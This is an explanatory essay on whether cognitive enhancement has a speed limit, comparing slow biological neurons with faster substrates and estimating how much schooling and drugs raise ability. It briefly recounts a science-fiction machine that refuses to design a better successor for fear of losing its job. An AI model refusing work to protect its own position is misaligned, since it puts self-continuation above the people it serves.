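# Is there a speed limit on enhancing a mind? Biological brains and faster substrates compared

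## What a speed limit on enhancement would limit

Cognitive enhancement is any change that makes a mind better at learning, remembering, reasoning or planning. Schooling does this slowly. People have also tried or proposed drugs, brain implants, genetic changes and transferring a mind to computer hardware. A speed limit on enhancement would be a ceiling on how much ability one individual could gain in a given time, whatever the method and however large the budget. Part of the reason to expect such a ceiling is that neurons signal slowly and brain tissue changes slowly, so the ceiling might lift if the mind ran on something faster than neurons.

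Discussions of this question often confuse the speed of thought, which is how quickly a mind gets through a given piece of thinking, with the rate of enhancement, which is the gain in cognitive ability per unit of time. Someone who began to think twice as fast would finish a crossword in half the time but might still fail on the same clues as before. A student halfway through a mathematics degree thinks about as fast as on the first day but can prove theorems they couldn't prove then.

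### Subjective time and calendar time

A mind's substrate is the physical material it runs on. Human minds run on neurons, and the alternative most writers on the subject consider is electronic circuits. The speed-up, *s*, is a mind's speed divided by that of an ordinary human brain, so a living human has an *s* of 1.

With a speed-up above 1, two clocks come apart. Calendar time is what clocks in the outside world measure. Subjective time is a count of how much thinking the mind gets done, in units of what an ordinary brain does in a second, a day or a year. In one calendar year, *s* subjective years pass. If *A* stands for the mind's ability, *t* for calendar time and *τ* for subjective time, then *τ* = *st*, and the chain rule gives

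d*A*/d*t* = *s* × d*A*/d*τ*

or, in words, the rate of enhancement per calendar year equals *s* times the rate per subjective year.

A calendar year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at a speed-up of one million, a subjective year takes about 31.6 seconds. A mind that learned as much per subjective year as a good student does in a calendar year would complete the equivalent of a four-year degree in a little over two minutes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), says that a mind at this speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That is about right, since a thousand subjective years would take about eight and three-quarter hours. Bostrom's description of how the world would appear to a fast mind is less accurate. He writes that at a speed-up of ten thousand,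 a dropped teacup would take several hours to reach the carpet, but a fall from table height would last a little over one subjective hour.

The formula yields a prediction only if we also assume that the rate per subjective year stays the same as *s* rises, and that assumption is safe only if improvement takes nothing but thinking. If some necessary step takes a fixed amount of calendar time, faster thinking doesn't shorten it, and the mind just spends more subjective time waiting. A mind sped up a million times that needed ten subjective years to absorb a new ability would finish in just over five minutes of calendar time. If it needed ten calendar years, it would live through ten million subjective years first. The effect of any proposed limit therefore depends heavily on whether the limit applies to subjective or calendar time.

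Subjective time in this sense measures how much work a mind does. How long that work feels to the mind is a harder question. Standard models of digital computation include the number of steps but not how long each step takes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, discusses a puzzle from Shiller: if someone pauses a computation for a thousand years midway through an experience, does the experience stretch over the gap, or does the subject feel nothing? The survey also cites O'Ritchie and Klein, who argue for a richer notion of computing in which correct timing is part of the task. If minds compute in that way, running one a million times faster might change what it computes, so a mind may not be fully separable from its clock speed.

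### Brain emulation

The usual proposal for greatly speeding up a human mind is brain emulation, or uploading, which means making a working copy of a particular brain and running it on a computer. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic procedure as scanning the brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

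Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system for the same inputs, within a tolerance. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. In their stricter wording, a system has an internal state, a rule that updates the state from moment to moment, and a rule that turns the state into outputs. An emulation must follow the same updating rule as the original, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, which would eventually make any copy diverge from its original, so Sandberg and Bostrom require only behaviour within the range that the original might have shown under the same noise. They also allow the copy to run at a different speed from the original, which is why emulation matters here.

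*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, using the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

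Nobody is close to emulating a human being. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues could cite several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains and simulations that approach the human brain in scale but greatly simplify its biophysics. No method had recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation. Whether an emulation would be conscious is a separate question. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median respondent gave a 90% probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle.

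Sandberg and Bostrom adopt the working hypothesis that emulating a brain would not require understanding it. A complete database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change state would be enough, even if nobody could explain how the parts produce intelligence. If that is right, engineers could run an emulated mind faster by applying the same rules more often per second, without knowing how to make it more capable. Emulation would then increase *s* without changing the rate per subjective year.

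### A faster mind and a better one

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called a human-equivalent mind on a very fast clock "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs in more than clock speed. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life, though he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Toby Walsh used the same example against believers in runaway machine intelligence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), adding that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training that a faster clock may not be able to replace. According to the summary of his book's third chapter in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom similarly distinguishes a speed superintelligence,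 which does what a human does but faster, from a quality superintelligence, which can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. His third type, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller intellects working together.

Not everyone accepts that speed and ability can be separated so cleanly. Roman Yampolskiy replied to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher on them. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) argues that an agent running faster than its surroundings can deliberate longer before it has to act. It therefore makes better decisions in the same amount of external time, even though each subjective hour of its thinking is no better than before. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and ability is not trivial to draw. The same problem arises in testing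 AI systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats processing speed as partly cognitive, because it depends on a system's thinking strategies, and partly a matter of hardware and networks.

A workable way round this is to compare minds over equal subjective time. If a fast mind and a slow one spend the same number of subjective hours on a problem, any remaining difference in performance is a difference in ability. This fits the convention in *The Singularity* (2010), where the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as an increase in intelligence. Under that convention, a larger *s* leaves *A* unchanged and affects only how quickly *A* might grow.

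Chalmers also assumes, as a simplification, that some measure of intelligence exists and applies to any system. Any figure for a rate of enhancement relies on a similar assumption, and computer chess shows how much the choice of measure matters. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy charted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Elo is the standard scale of playing strength, on which a player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. Over more than thirty years the ratings climbed in nearly a straight line, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. The post takes this as a sign that exponential inputs produced only linear gains in ability. But each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the programs improved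 exponentially. General intelligence has no scale as well defined as Elo.

### One individual or a line of successors

Much of this debate goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one.

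Good expected computers to reach perhaps a million times the brain's pulse rate. He thought that even at that speed, an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do an enormous number of things in parallel, as the brain does with its billions of cortical neurons.

Good's argument is mostly about growth across a line of machines, in which each generation designs the next and no single machine has to change. A designer can discard the old architecture and start afresh, but a mind being enhanced has to keep working throughout and, if it cares about surviving, remain the same individual. A limit on how fast one mind can change would therefore not apply to a succession of minds, and a rapid succession would be poor evidence that any one mind could change as quickly. Good did mention the individual case, almost as a joke. He recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design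 a better one for fear of losing its job, and remarked that such a machine could instead "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

According to Chalmers, academics largely ignored the article at the time, and later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at privately organised workshops. Much of it came from transhumanists, who favour using technology to take people beyond their present biological limits, and whose writing in the 1990s and 2000s added the enhancement of existing people to the discussion. Vinge's essay lists improving human intellect biologically as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence. He also thought that amplifying human minds by joining them closely to computers would probably be easier than building artificial minds from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.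 Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that emulation might be a radical new form of human enhancement. Chalmers then set out the argument for professional philosophers. He separated Good's intelligence explosion from the "speed explosion", in which faster computers design still faster ones, and held that either could happen without the other. He also asked whether a person's identity could survive the enhancement of their mind.

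### Where a limit could come from

Several different things could limit how fast one individual's ability can grow. Physical limits come from the signalling speed, energy use and heat of the substrate, whether neurons or circuits. Biological limits come from how fast living tissue can grow, rewire itself and recover. Practical limits would come from the experiments, manufacturing and other outside work that improving a mind may require, since that work goes at its own pace however fast the mind thinks. Psychological limits would arise if a mind needs time to absorb a new ability before it can use it well or take on another. Limits of identity and values concern whether the enhanced person is still the same person and still cares about the same things. One such limit comes from gradualism, the philosopher Mark Walker's name for the view that a person can survive radical change so long as it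 happens gradually.

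## How slow neurons limit thinking in a living brain

Slow signaling between neurons physically limits how fast a living human brain can think. One neuron takes several thousandths of a second to affect another, because charged atoms have to cross a membrane and molecules have to drift across a gap.

### From one neuron to the next

A neuron receives signals on its branches and keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When enough incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, ion channels (tiny valves that let charged atoms through) open in a chain reaction and the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. A neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so the information is in when and how often it fires.

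After a spike, the channels that started it lock shut for a millisecond or two, and the neuron can't fire again until they reset. A recovery period of two milliseconds caps the firing rate at 500 spikes a second. A few specialised neurons approach a thousand in short bursts, but most stay far below their cap. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the average rate in the mammalian cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at only a few spikes a second.

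The spike travels along the axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output. Thin, bare axons conduct at roughly 0.5 to 2 metres a second. Many others are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes the spike jump from one gap in the wrapping to the next, and the thickest of these reach about 120 metres a second. A signal crossing 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a human brain, takes 150 milliseconds at 1 metre a second, 15 milliseconds at 10 metres a second, and 1.5 milliseconds at 100 metres a second.

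At most synapses, the junctions between neurons, the signal then changes from electrical to chemical. The spike lets calcium into the end of the axon, the calcium triggers the release of transmitter molecules into a gap about 20 nanometres wide, and the molecules open channels on the far side. This takes about half a millisecond at the fastest synapses and several milliseconds at slower ones. Brains also contain electrical synapses, which have almost no delay, but current usually flows through them in both directions. One neuron also can't easily use them to silence another, which brain circuits need to do all the time.

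A neuron usually has to add up many inputs before it fires, which takes from a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds. In total, passing a signal from one neuron to the next takes perhaps 5 or 10 milliseconds between neighbouring cells, and often 20 or more between cells at opposite ends of the brain. At 10 metres a second, travel alone would take 30 milliseconds for a message from the back of the brain to the front and a reply, so at most sixteen such exchanges fit into half a second.

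### The hundred-step argument

In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued from these delays that the brain must get its results from very many neurons working at once. People can recognise a picture, or choose a response to it, in about half a second. If a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to do anything useful, half a second allows only a hundred steps in sequence. Artificial-intelligence programs of the time needed millions of steps for comparable tasks, so the brain can't be running programs of that kind.

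The argument limits how many steps can occur in sequence when each depends on the one before, but it doesn't limit the total amount of work. The human cortex has billions of neurons, so even at a few spikes a second each, they produce billions of spikes during a half-second decision.

The figure of a hundred steps is rough, because nobody has a precise definition of a step. Zheng and Meister cite evidence that a single fibre of the optic nerve can time its spikes to within a millisecond, and steps that short would allow 500 in the half-second. A neuron that takes 20 milliseconds to add up its inputs would allow only 25. Getting signals in from the eye and out to the muscles also takes up part of the half-second. These corrections change the figure by a factor of a few in either direction, which is too little to affect the conclusion, since the gap to be explained was between hundreds of steps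 and millions.

The limit is also much looser for slow thinking. A chess player who ponders a move for ten minutes has time for 120,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, and someone who spends an hour on a proof has time for 720,000. The argument limits how fast a brain can think, but it doesn't rule out a slow brain eventually finding any particular idea. If every process in a brain ran ten times faster, a half-second decision would take 50 milliseconds and still involve about a hundred steps.

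### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, asked how much a person can decide per second, regardless of what the neurons are doing. Their unit is the bit, the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. In Twenty Questions, twenty yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits, can pick out one item from about a million. Since the person being questioned thinks of that item within a few seconds, Zheng and Meister put the speed of unconstrained thinking at 10 bits a second or less.

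Their general method begins with a task that has a right answer, so that they can separate the actions that matter from those that don't. The information in a person's behaviour is then

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

where *H*(*A*) is the observer's uncertainty about which action will come next, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty left over once the observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. For a performance without mistakes the second term is zero. A good typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text.

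Zheng and Meister compiled their survey without running new experiments. Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* describes how they searched published studies, popular articles and Guinness World Records for timed performances and converted each one into bits.

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits recalled after 5 minutes' study | 5 |
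| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Reaction times with two to ten lamps | 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Moving the forearm between small targets | Best speed in short bursts | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
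| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Rate of speech sounds | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Glimpses of half a second | 30–50 |

The lamp experiment goes back to William Hick, who found in 1952 that reaction time rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Each extra bit of choice therefore adds the same amount of time, about a fifth of a second at 5 bits a second. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* notes the surprising implication that people process information at the same rate however difficult the task is.

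"Ten" is a rough figure, since the highest entries are about ten times the lowest. Some of the spread comes from the level at which researchers measure. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits a second for speech counted by its sounds and about 13 for speech counted by its words. The survey also contains at least one mistake. Zheng and Meister put top Tetris players at about 7 bits a second, based on 36 possible placements for a piece and three or four pieces a second. But a choice among 36 placements is 5.2 bits, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits a second. These problems would matter little to their main point, which concerns a far larger ratio.

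A cone cell, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in each eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. At a strongly driven rate of 50 spikes a second and about 2 bits per spike, it could carry 100 million bits a second, so circuits inside the eye have already compressed the picture at least tenfold. A typist's keystrokes carry only 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister take sensory input to be a billion bits a second and calculate that this is 100 million times the rate a person uses. A single cortical neuron firing at its usual few spikes a second transmits about as much as the whole person, 10 bits a second.

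Slow fingers and tongues don't seem to be the cause. In blindfold cubing, looking at the cube takes about as long as solving it. If the hands were the bottleneck, solving would take much longer than looking. Meister makes the same point about the larynx in The Transmitter's interview *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*.

If people take in about 10 bits a second when they learn, their rate of intake would limit their learning long before they ran out of storage. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorised at that rate, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire about 30 billion bits. They put the capacity of the brain's synapses at up to 500 trillion bits, more than ten thousand times as much. They think this is a large overestimate, since it assumes that every combination of synapse strengths makes a working brain, but even a hundredth of it would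 leave ample space. At 10 bits a second, eight hours of study every day for four years would bring in at most about 420 million bits.

### What the ten bits leave out

In 2025, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, had already told The New York Times (2024) that his main reservation was that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give a vastly higher rate, but he called their argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight".

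Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints, ten possible positions for each and ten readings a second. This calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely. Real joints move together and predictably, and much of their variation doesn't affect whether a person stays upright, so balance must require fewer bits at that level of detail, though finer readings would raise the figure. Nobody appears to have measured the rate for balance using a criterion as clear as a correctly typed letter is for typing.

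Meister told Neith that unconscious processing might in principle be much faster, but that he knew of no case where someone had demonstrably learned something or responded in a way that required such speed. The survey's best example for his view concerns kittens that experimenters raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual wiring changed, but they learned only that edges lie within about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the full 180, which amounts to about 2 bits. Meister's argument has some force as a claim about learning, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's objection, which is about the information a nervous system uses from moment to moment and then discards.

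Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, a preprint on brain implants, suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. A skilled cuber chooses which face to turn a few times a second, and Zheng and Meister's measure counts those choices. Each turn also requires grip, finger placement, correction by touch and considerable help from the cube's mechanism. The spinal cord, the cerebellum (a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement) and long practice handle most of this, and the measure leaves it out because it only carries out a choice already made. Language works similarly, since a few words can call up much that speaker and listener already share. Jiang also cautions that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings might exist behind the behaviour, and treats its size as an open empirical question.

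Zheng and Meister don't seem to have published an answer to the reply. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, cites the reply as a sign of how unwelcome their claim is, but uses the contrast between fast senses and slow throughput to argue that brains have more than one kind of memory. The disagreement is narrower than the reply's title suggests. Both sides accept that deliberate, reportable choice is slow. Its rate matters most for learning mathematics or planning a career, but is a poor guide for learning to ride a bicycle.

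### Slow neurons or a single file?

One line of work supports the idea that slow neurons explain the 10 bits. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* describes a simulation in which a decision-maker gathers information from neurons that signal by their firing rate. The time to transmit a message grew linearly with the amount of information in it, as in Hick's experiment. On this account, people react slowly because spikes deliver a limited amount of information per second.

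Slow neurons alone don't easily explain slow thinking, because brains have so many of them. If one cortical neuron can send 10 bits a second, a thousand neurons carrying different information should send far more. Zheng and Meister consider whether noise or duplication uses up the extra capacity, and reject both explanations. A single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as accurately as the whole monkey does. In the primate retina, only one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, with little overlap, so there are hardly any duplicates to average over.

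They also doubt that decisions need many neurons. A realistic model of a simple decision circuit uses 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of those circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, sorted photographs into a thousand categories with 650,000 units, equivalent to a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly lives its whole life with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that handles planning and control, has as many neurons as 5,000 flies.

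People cannot pursue several lines of thought in parallel. Someone with two tasks has to finish deciding about one before starting to decide about the other. At a party we follow one conversation, although the ear processes many frequencies at the same time. Chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be an enormous advantage. Zheng and Meister suspect that we inherited this limit from the first nervous systems, which probably steered small animals towards food. An animal can be in only one place, so it needs to choose only one direction. Thought may have taken over that machinery and kept its limit of one choice at a time.

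They acknowledge that this history doesn't identify the part of the brain that forces thoughts to occur one at a time, and that nobody else has identified it either. They suggest that all the neurons are used for switching between subtasks. Making tea involves about 45 small subtasks, each of which needs different information from the senses, and rerouting that information every few tenths of a second may take a lot of circuitry. Experiments in which an animal repeats one simple choice thousands of times would never reveal this. In Neith's article, the behavioural economist Colin Camerer similarly complains about experiments that are too easy to show what the inner brain can do.

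The rate of 10 bits a second depends on how many choices a person makes per second, how many bits each choice contains, and how many choices run in parallel. Slow neurons limit the number of choices per second, for the reasons Feldman and Ballard gave. The number running in parallel depends on how the brain is organised, and in people it is close to one. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister points out that a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits a second each would make the discrepancy much less extreme. They would total 10,000 bits a second without any neuron working faster. Organisation therefore seems to account for most of the ratio of 100 million, and neural delays for the pace of each thought.

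The two causes have different consequences for enhancement. Speeding up every process in a brain tenfold, without changing its organisation, would give 100 bits per calendar second but still 10 bits per subjective second. Reorganising the brain to think several things at once could raise the rate in subjective time too. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told the same magazine that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome the limit, but also that nobody knows why it exists and that evolutionary history is the likely reason. If he's right about the reason, the limit isn't a law of physics, and he needs more evidence to support his doubts about engineering.

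### Why a bigger or faster brain is not a simple fix

*The Limits of Intelligence*, a Scientific American article by Douglas Fox, explains why adding neurons to a brain or speeding up their signals creates new problems.

Signals have farther to travel in a larger brain. An elephant's brain is about five million times larger than a honeybee's, and a signal takes more than a hundred times as long to cross it. In most mammals, larger brains also have larger neurons, which pack less densely and so need even longer axons to connect them. Keeping every neuron equally well connected would take an impossible amount of wiring, so large brains group neurons into tightly linked modules with few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi tells Fox that features people once took as signs of intelligence, such as a large number of specialised areas, may be mostly a way to limit the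 wiring.

Thicker axons would make up for the distance by carrying spikes faster, but they use more energy and take up more space. According to Fox, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its spikes only about 40% faster. On those figures, speed grows as the square root of width, so doubling the speed takes four times the width, four times the energy and sixteen times the cross-section. If evolution had thickened the fibres between the two hemispheres enough to cancel the extra delay in larger brains, the thicker bundle would have pushed the hemispheres apart and made the signals travel further. Wiring already takes up a growing share of brain volume as brains get larger.

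Brains get round this partly through a small number of thick, fast axons that link distant regions. Jiang describes work by György Buzsáki and colleagues on brain rhythms, the regular waves of activity that co-ordinate neurons. The fast axons may be why these rhythms have kept much the same frequencies while mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution. Buzsáki has also suggested that muscle sets the speed of the rhythms. The proteins that make muscles contract differ little between mammals, and commands to muscles have to arrive within similar windows of time. If he is right, a brain that thought much faster would still have to time its commands to suit an unchanged body.

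Making the parts smaller would shorten every distance, but it would also make signals noisier. Heat alone can flip an ion channel open or shut. Neurons usually have enough channels that a few accidental openings make no difference, but a thin axon has room for only a few channels. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that in axons narrower than about 150 to 200 nanometres, one channel opening by accident can set off a false spike. Fox reports that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but opening them to send a signal would take more energy.

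Firing more often also takes more energy. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body spends at rest, and in the cortex about 80% of the energy goes to communication. If those proportions hold throughout the brain and the energy used for communication rises in proportion to firing, doubling every neuron's firing rate would raise the brain's energy use from 20% to 36% of what the whole body now uses at rest. A well-fed person could easily supply that. A tenfold increase would raise it to 164%, so the brain alone would use considerably more energy than the whole resting body does now, and would have to get rid of the heat. Even this wouldn't make thinking ten times faster, because firing more often doesn't make spikes travel or cross synapses any faster.

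In *Evolution of the Human Brain* (2014), Michel Hofman argued from the geometry and energy use of the cortex that processing capacity would peak at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, between two and three times the present human volume, and that larger brains would become less efficient. The figure extrapolates trends in living primates well beyond the largest primate brain, so it is better treated as a rough guess than as a firm limit. Laughlin told Fox that he doubts brain function has any hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and that he expects diminishing returns instead.

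### Bird brains as a test

Primates fit more neurons into a given brain mass than most mammals do, which suggests that mammalian brains in general are not at a physical limit. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles, whereas in rodents it rises by only about 60%. According to Fox, a human brain fits about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to hold that many.

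Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in *Birds Have Primate-Like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (2016) that parrots and songbirds have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque monkey, though its brain weighs only about a quarter as much. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues found in *Avian Neurons Consume Three Times Less Glucose than Mammalian Neurons* (2022) that pigeon neurons also use only about a third as much glucose as those of mammals. The density and energy use of mammalian neurons are therefore compromises that evolution reached in one lineage, and birds evolved better ones. Myelin is an older example of one lineage evolving a better solution than another. Squid have none, so a squid's giant axon has to be around half a millimetre wide to carry a spike at about 25 metres a second,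 while a myelinated axon in a mammal reaches the same speed at a width of around 4 or 5 thousandths of a millimetre.

Birds' neurons still use the same kinds of ion channel and chemical synapse, and are subject to the same thermal noise. A minimum width for reliable axons and some delay at every chemical synapse look like real limits on anything made of neurons. There may also be little room left for evolution to improve the circuits. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at Bremen, tells Fox that the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals, and several lineages seldom reach the same design unless it is hard to improve on. This is weaker evidence than the noise calculation, because evolution can only modify what already exists, and lineages that began with similar parts might have got stuck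 with similar designs.

Packing a human brain's neurons as densely as a bird's would do little to speed up thought. Doubling the density brings neurons closer together by a factor of only 1.26, the cube root of two. In a human brain with a parrot's neuron density, but the same number of neurons and the same axon speeds, a signal would take about 12 milliseconds to travel from back to front instead of 15. Nobody knows whether such dense packing would work at human size, since a macaw's brain weighs only about 20 grams.

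## How quickly a living brain can be improved

Nobody can repack a living person's neurons, but that person can still become more able. The rate of enhancement depends on the size of the gain and on the delay, meaning the calendar time between starting an intervention and being able to use the result. A large gain that takes twenty years can give a lower rate than a small one that arrives every year.

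Researchers usually report gains in IQ points. Test designers scale IQ so that each age group has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. Because the scale compares people of the same age, a child whose IQ stays at 100 from age ten to age twenty becomes much more able without gaining a point. A three-point gain from an intervention means the person scores three points higher than they would have without it.

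### From a synapse to a skill

Learning starts at the synapses. When one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, calcium flows into the receiving cell and activates enzymes that add transmitter receptors to the synapse. Within minutes, the same incoming spike has a larger effect. This early strengthening relies on proteins already in the cell and usually fades within a few hours.

To make the change last, the neuron has to switch on genes and make new proteins. A ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, adds about five amino acids a second, so a protein of 500 amino acids takes under two minutes. Copying a long gene can take half an hour or more, and the products then have to reach the right synapses. In the 1960s the biochemist Bernard Agranoff and his colleagues injected goldfish with a drug that blocks protein production. Fish injected straight after training had forgotten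 the lesson a few days later, while fish injected an hour after training remembered it.

During deep sleep, the hippocampus, a brain structure that records new events, replays the day's patterns of activity, which appears to strengthen connections in the cortex. In rats, a replay runs several times faster than the original experience, but the memory still takes weeks to become independent of the hippocampus. When experimenters destroyed the hippocampus a day after a frightening event, rats lost their fear of the place where it had happened. Rats that had the same operation four weeks after the event mostly stayed afraid.

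Cramming doesn't avoid these delays. Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues (2008) taught obscure facts to more than 1,300 people, let them review the facts once, and tested them up to a year later. People who took the latest test remembered most if they had reviewed the facts about three weeks after first learning them. Larger bodies of knowledge take years to learn. Trainee London taxi drivers spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire (2011) found that the rear of the hippocampus had grown in the trainees who qualified, but not in those who failed.

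Growing the brain takes longest. A child's brain reaches about nine-tenths of its adult volume by the age of six, but the prefrontal cortex goes on removing surplus synapses into the twenties. Part of this timetable seems to be set within the neurons themselves, because human neurons grafted into a mouse's brain still take many months to mature, while mouse neurons take weeks. The timetable isn't completely fixed, since Ryohei Iwata and colleagues (2023) made human neurons mature faster in the laboratory by raising the activity of their mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. Nobody knows whether a whole brain that matured faster would be as capable, and a shorter childhood would leave less time to learn.

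All of these steps take calendar time in a living person. A student can study for more hours a day but can't make ribosomes work faster or complete four weeks of consolidation in a weekend.

### What a year of schooling adds

Schooling has the best evidence of any method for raising intelligence. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. It included only studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of more intelligent people to stay in education longer.

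Some of those studies compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. The extra year added 5.2 IQ points. Other studies used changes in the law that made pupils stay in school longer, and the gain was 2.1 points a year. A third group compared people who had the same IQ score when young but then got different amounts of education, and the gain was 1.2 points a year.

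*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* disputes the lowest figure, which it treats as the effect of higher education. An IQ test measures ability with some error, so two people with the same early score can differ in true ability, and the abler one is more likely to go to university. Adjusting for the early score removes only part of this difference, and the rest looks like an effect of education. Correcting for measurement error shrinks the apparent benefit.

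The evidence for earlier schooling is stronger. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Researchers used the IQ tests that over 100,000 men took at 19 for military service to estimate a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year, as *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* recounts. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a natural experiment, and estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, a year.

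What schooling improves is less clear. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schools mainly train knowledge and specific skills, although practice at reasoning and remembering might carry over to other tasks. The paper that recounts the Norwegian study also reports results from about 1,100 Scots who took an IQ test at 11 and further tests at about 70. Improvement on particular tests explained education's benefit better than a rise in general ability did.

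A reasonable estimate is that an extra year of school adds 1 to 5 IQ points, with the lower end more plausible for adults. Each study measures the effect of a little more schooling at a particular age, and nobody has shown that the gains keep adding up, so multiplying the estimate by twelve or sixteen years would be a mistake.

### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Drugs act much faster than schooling. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, take effect within a few hours. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in healthy adults who weren't short of sleep and found average improvements of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil. On the IQ scale these would be about 3 and 2 points, though most of the trials tested things like memory and attention. They found no reliable improvement for d-amphetamine.

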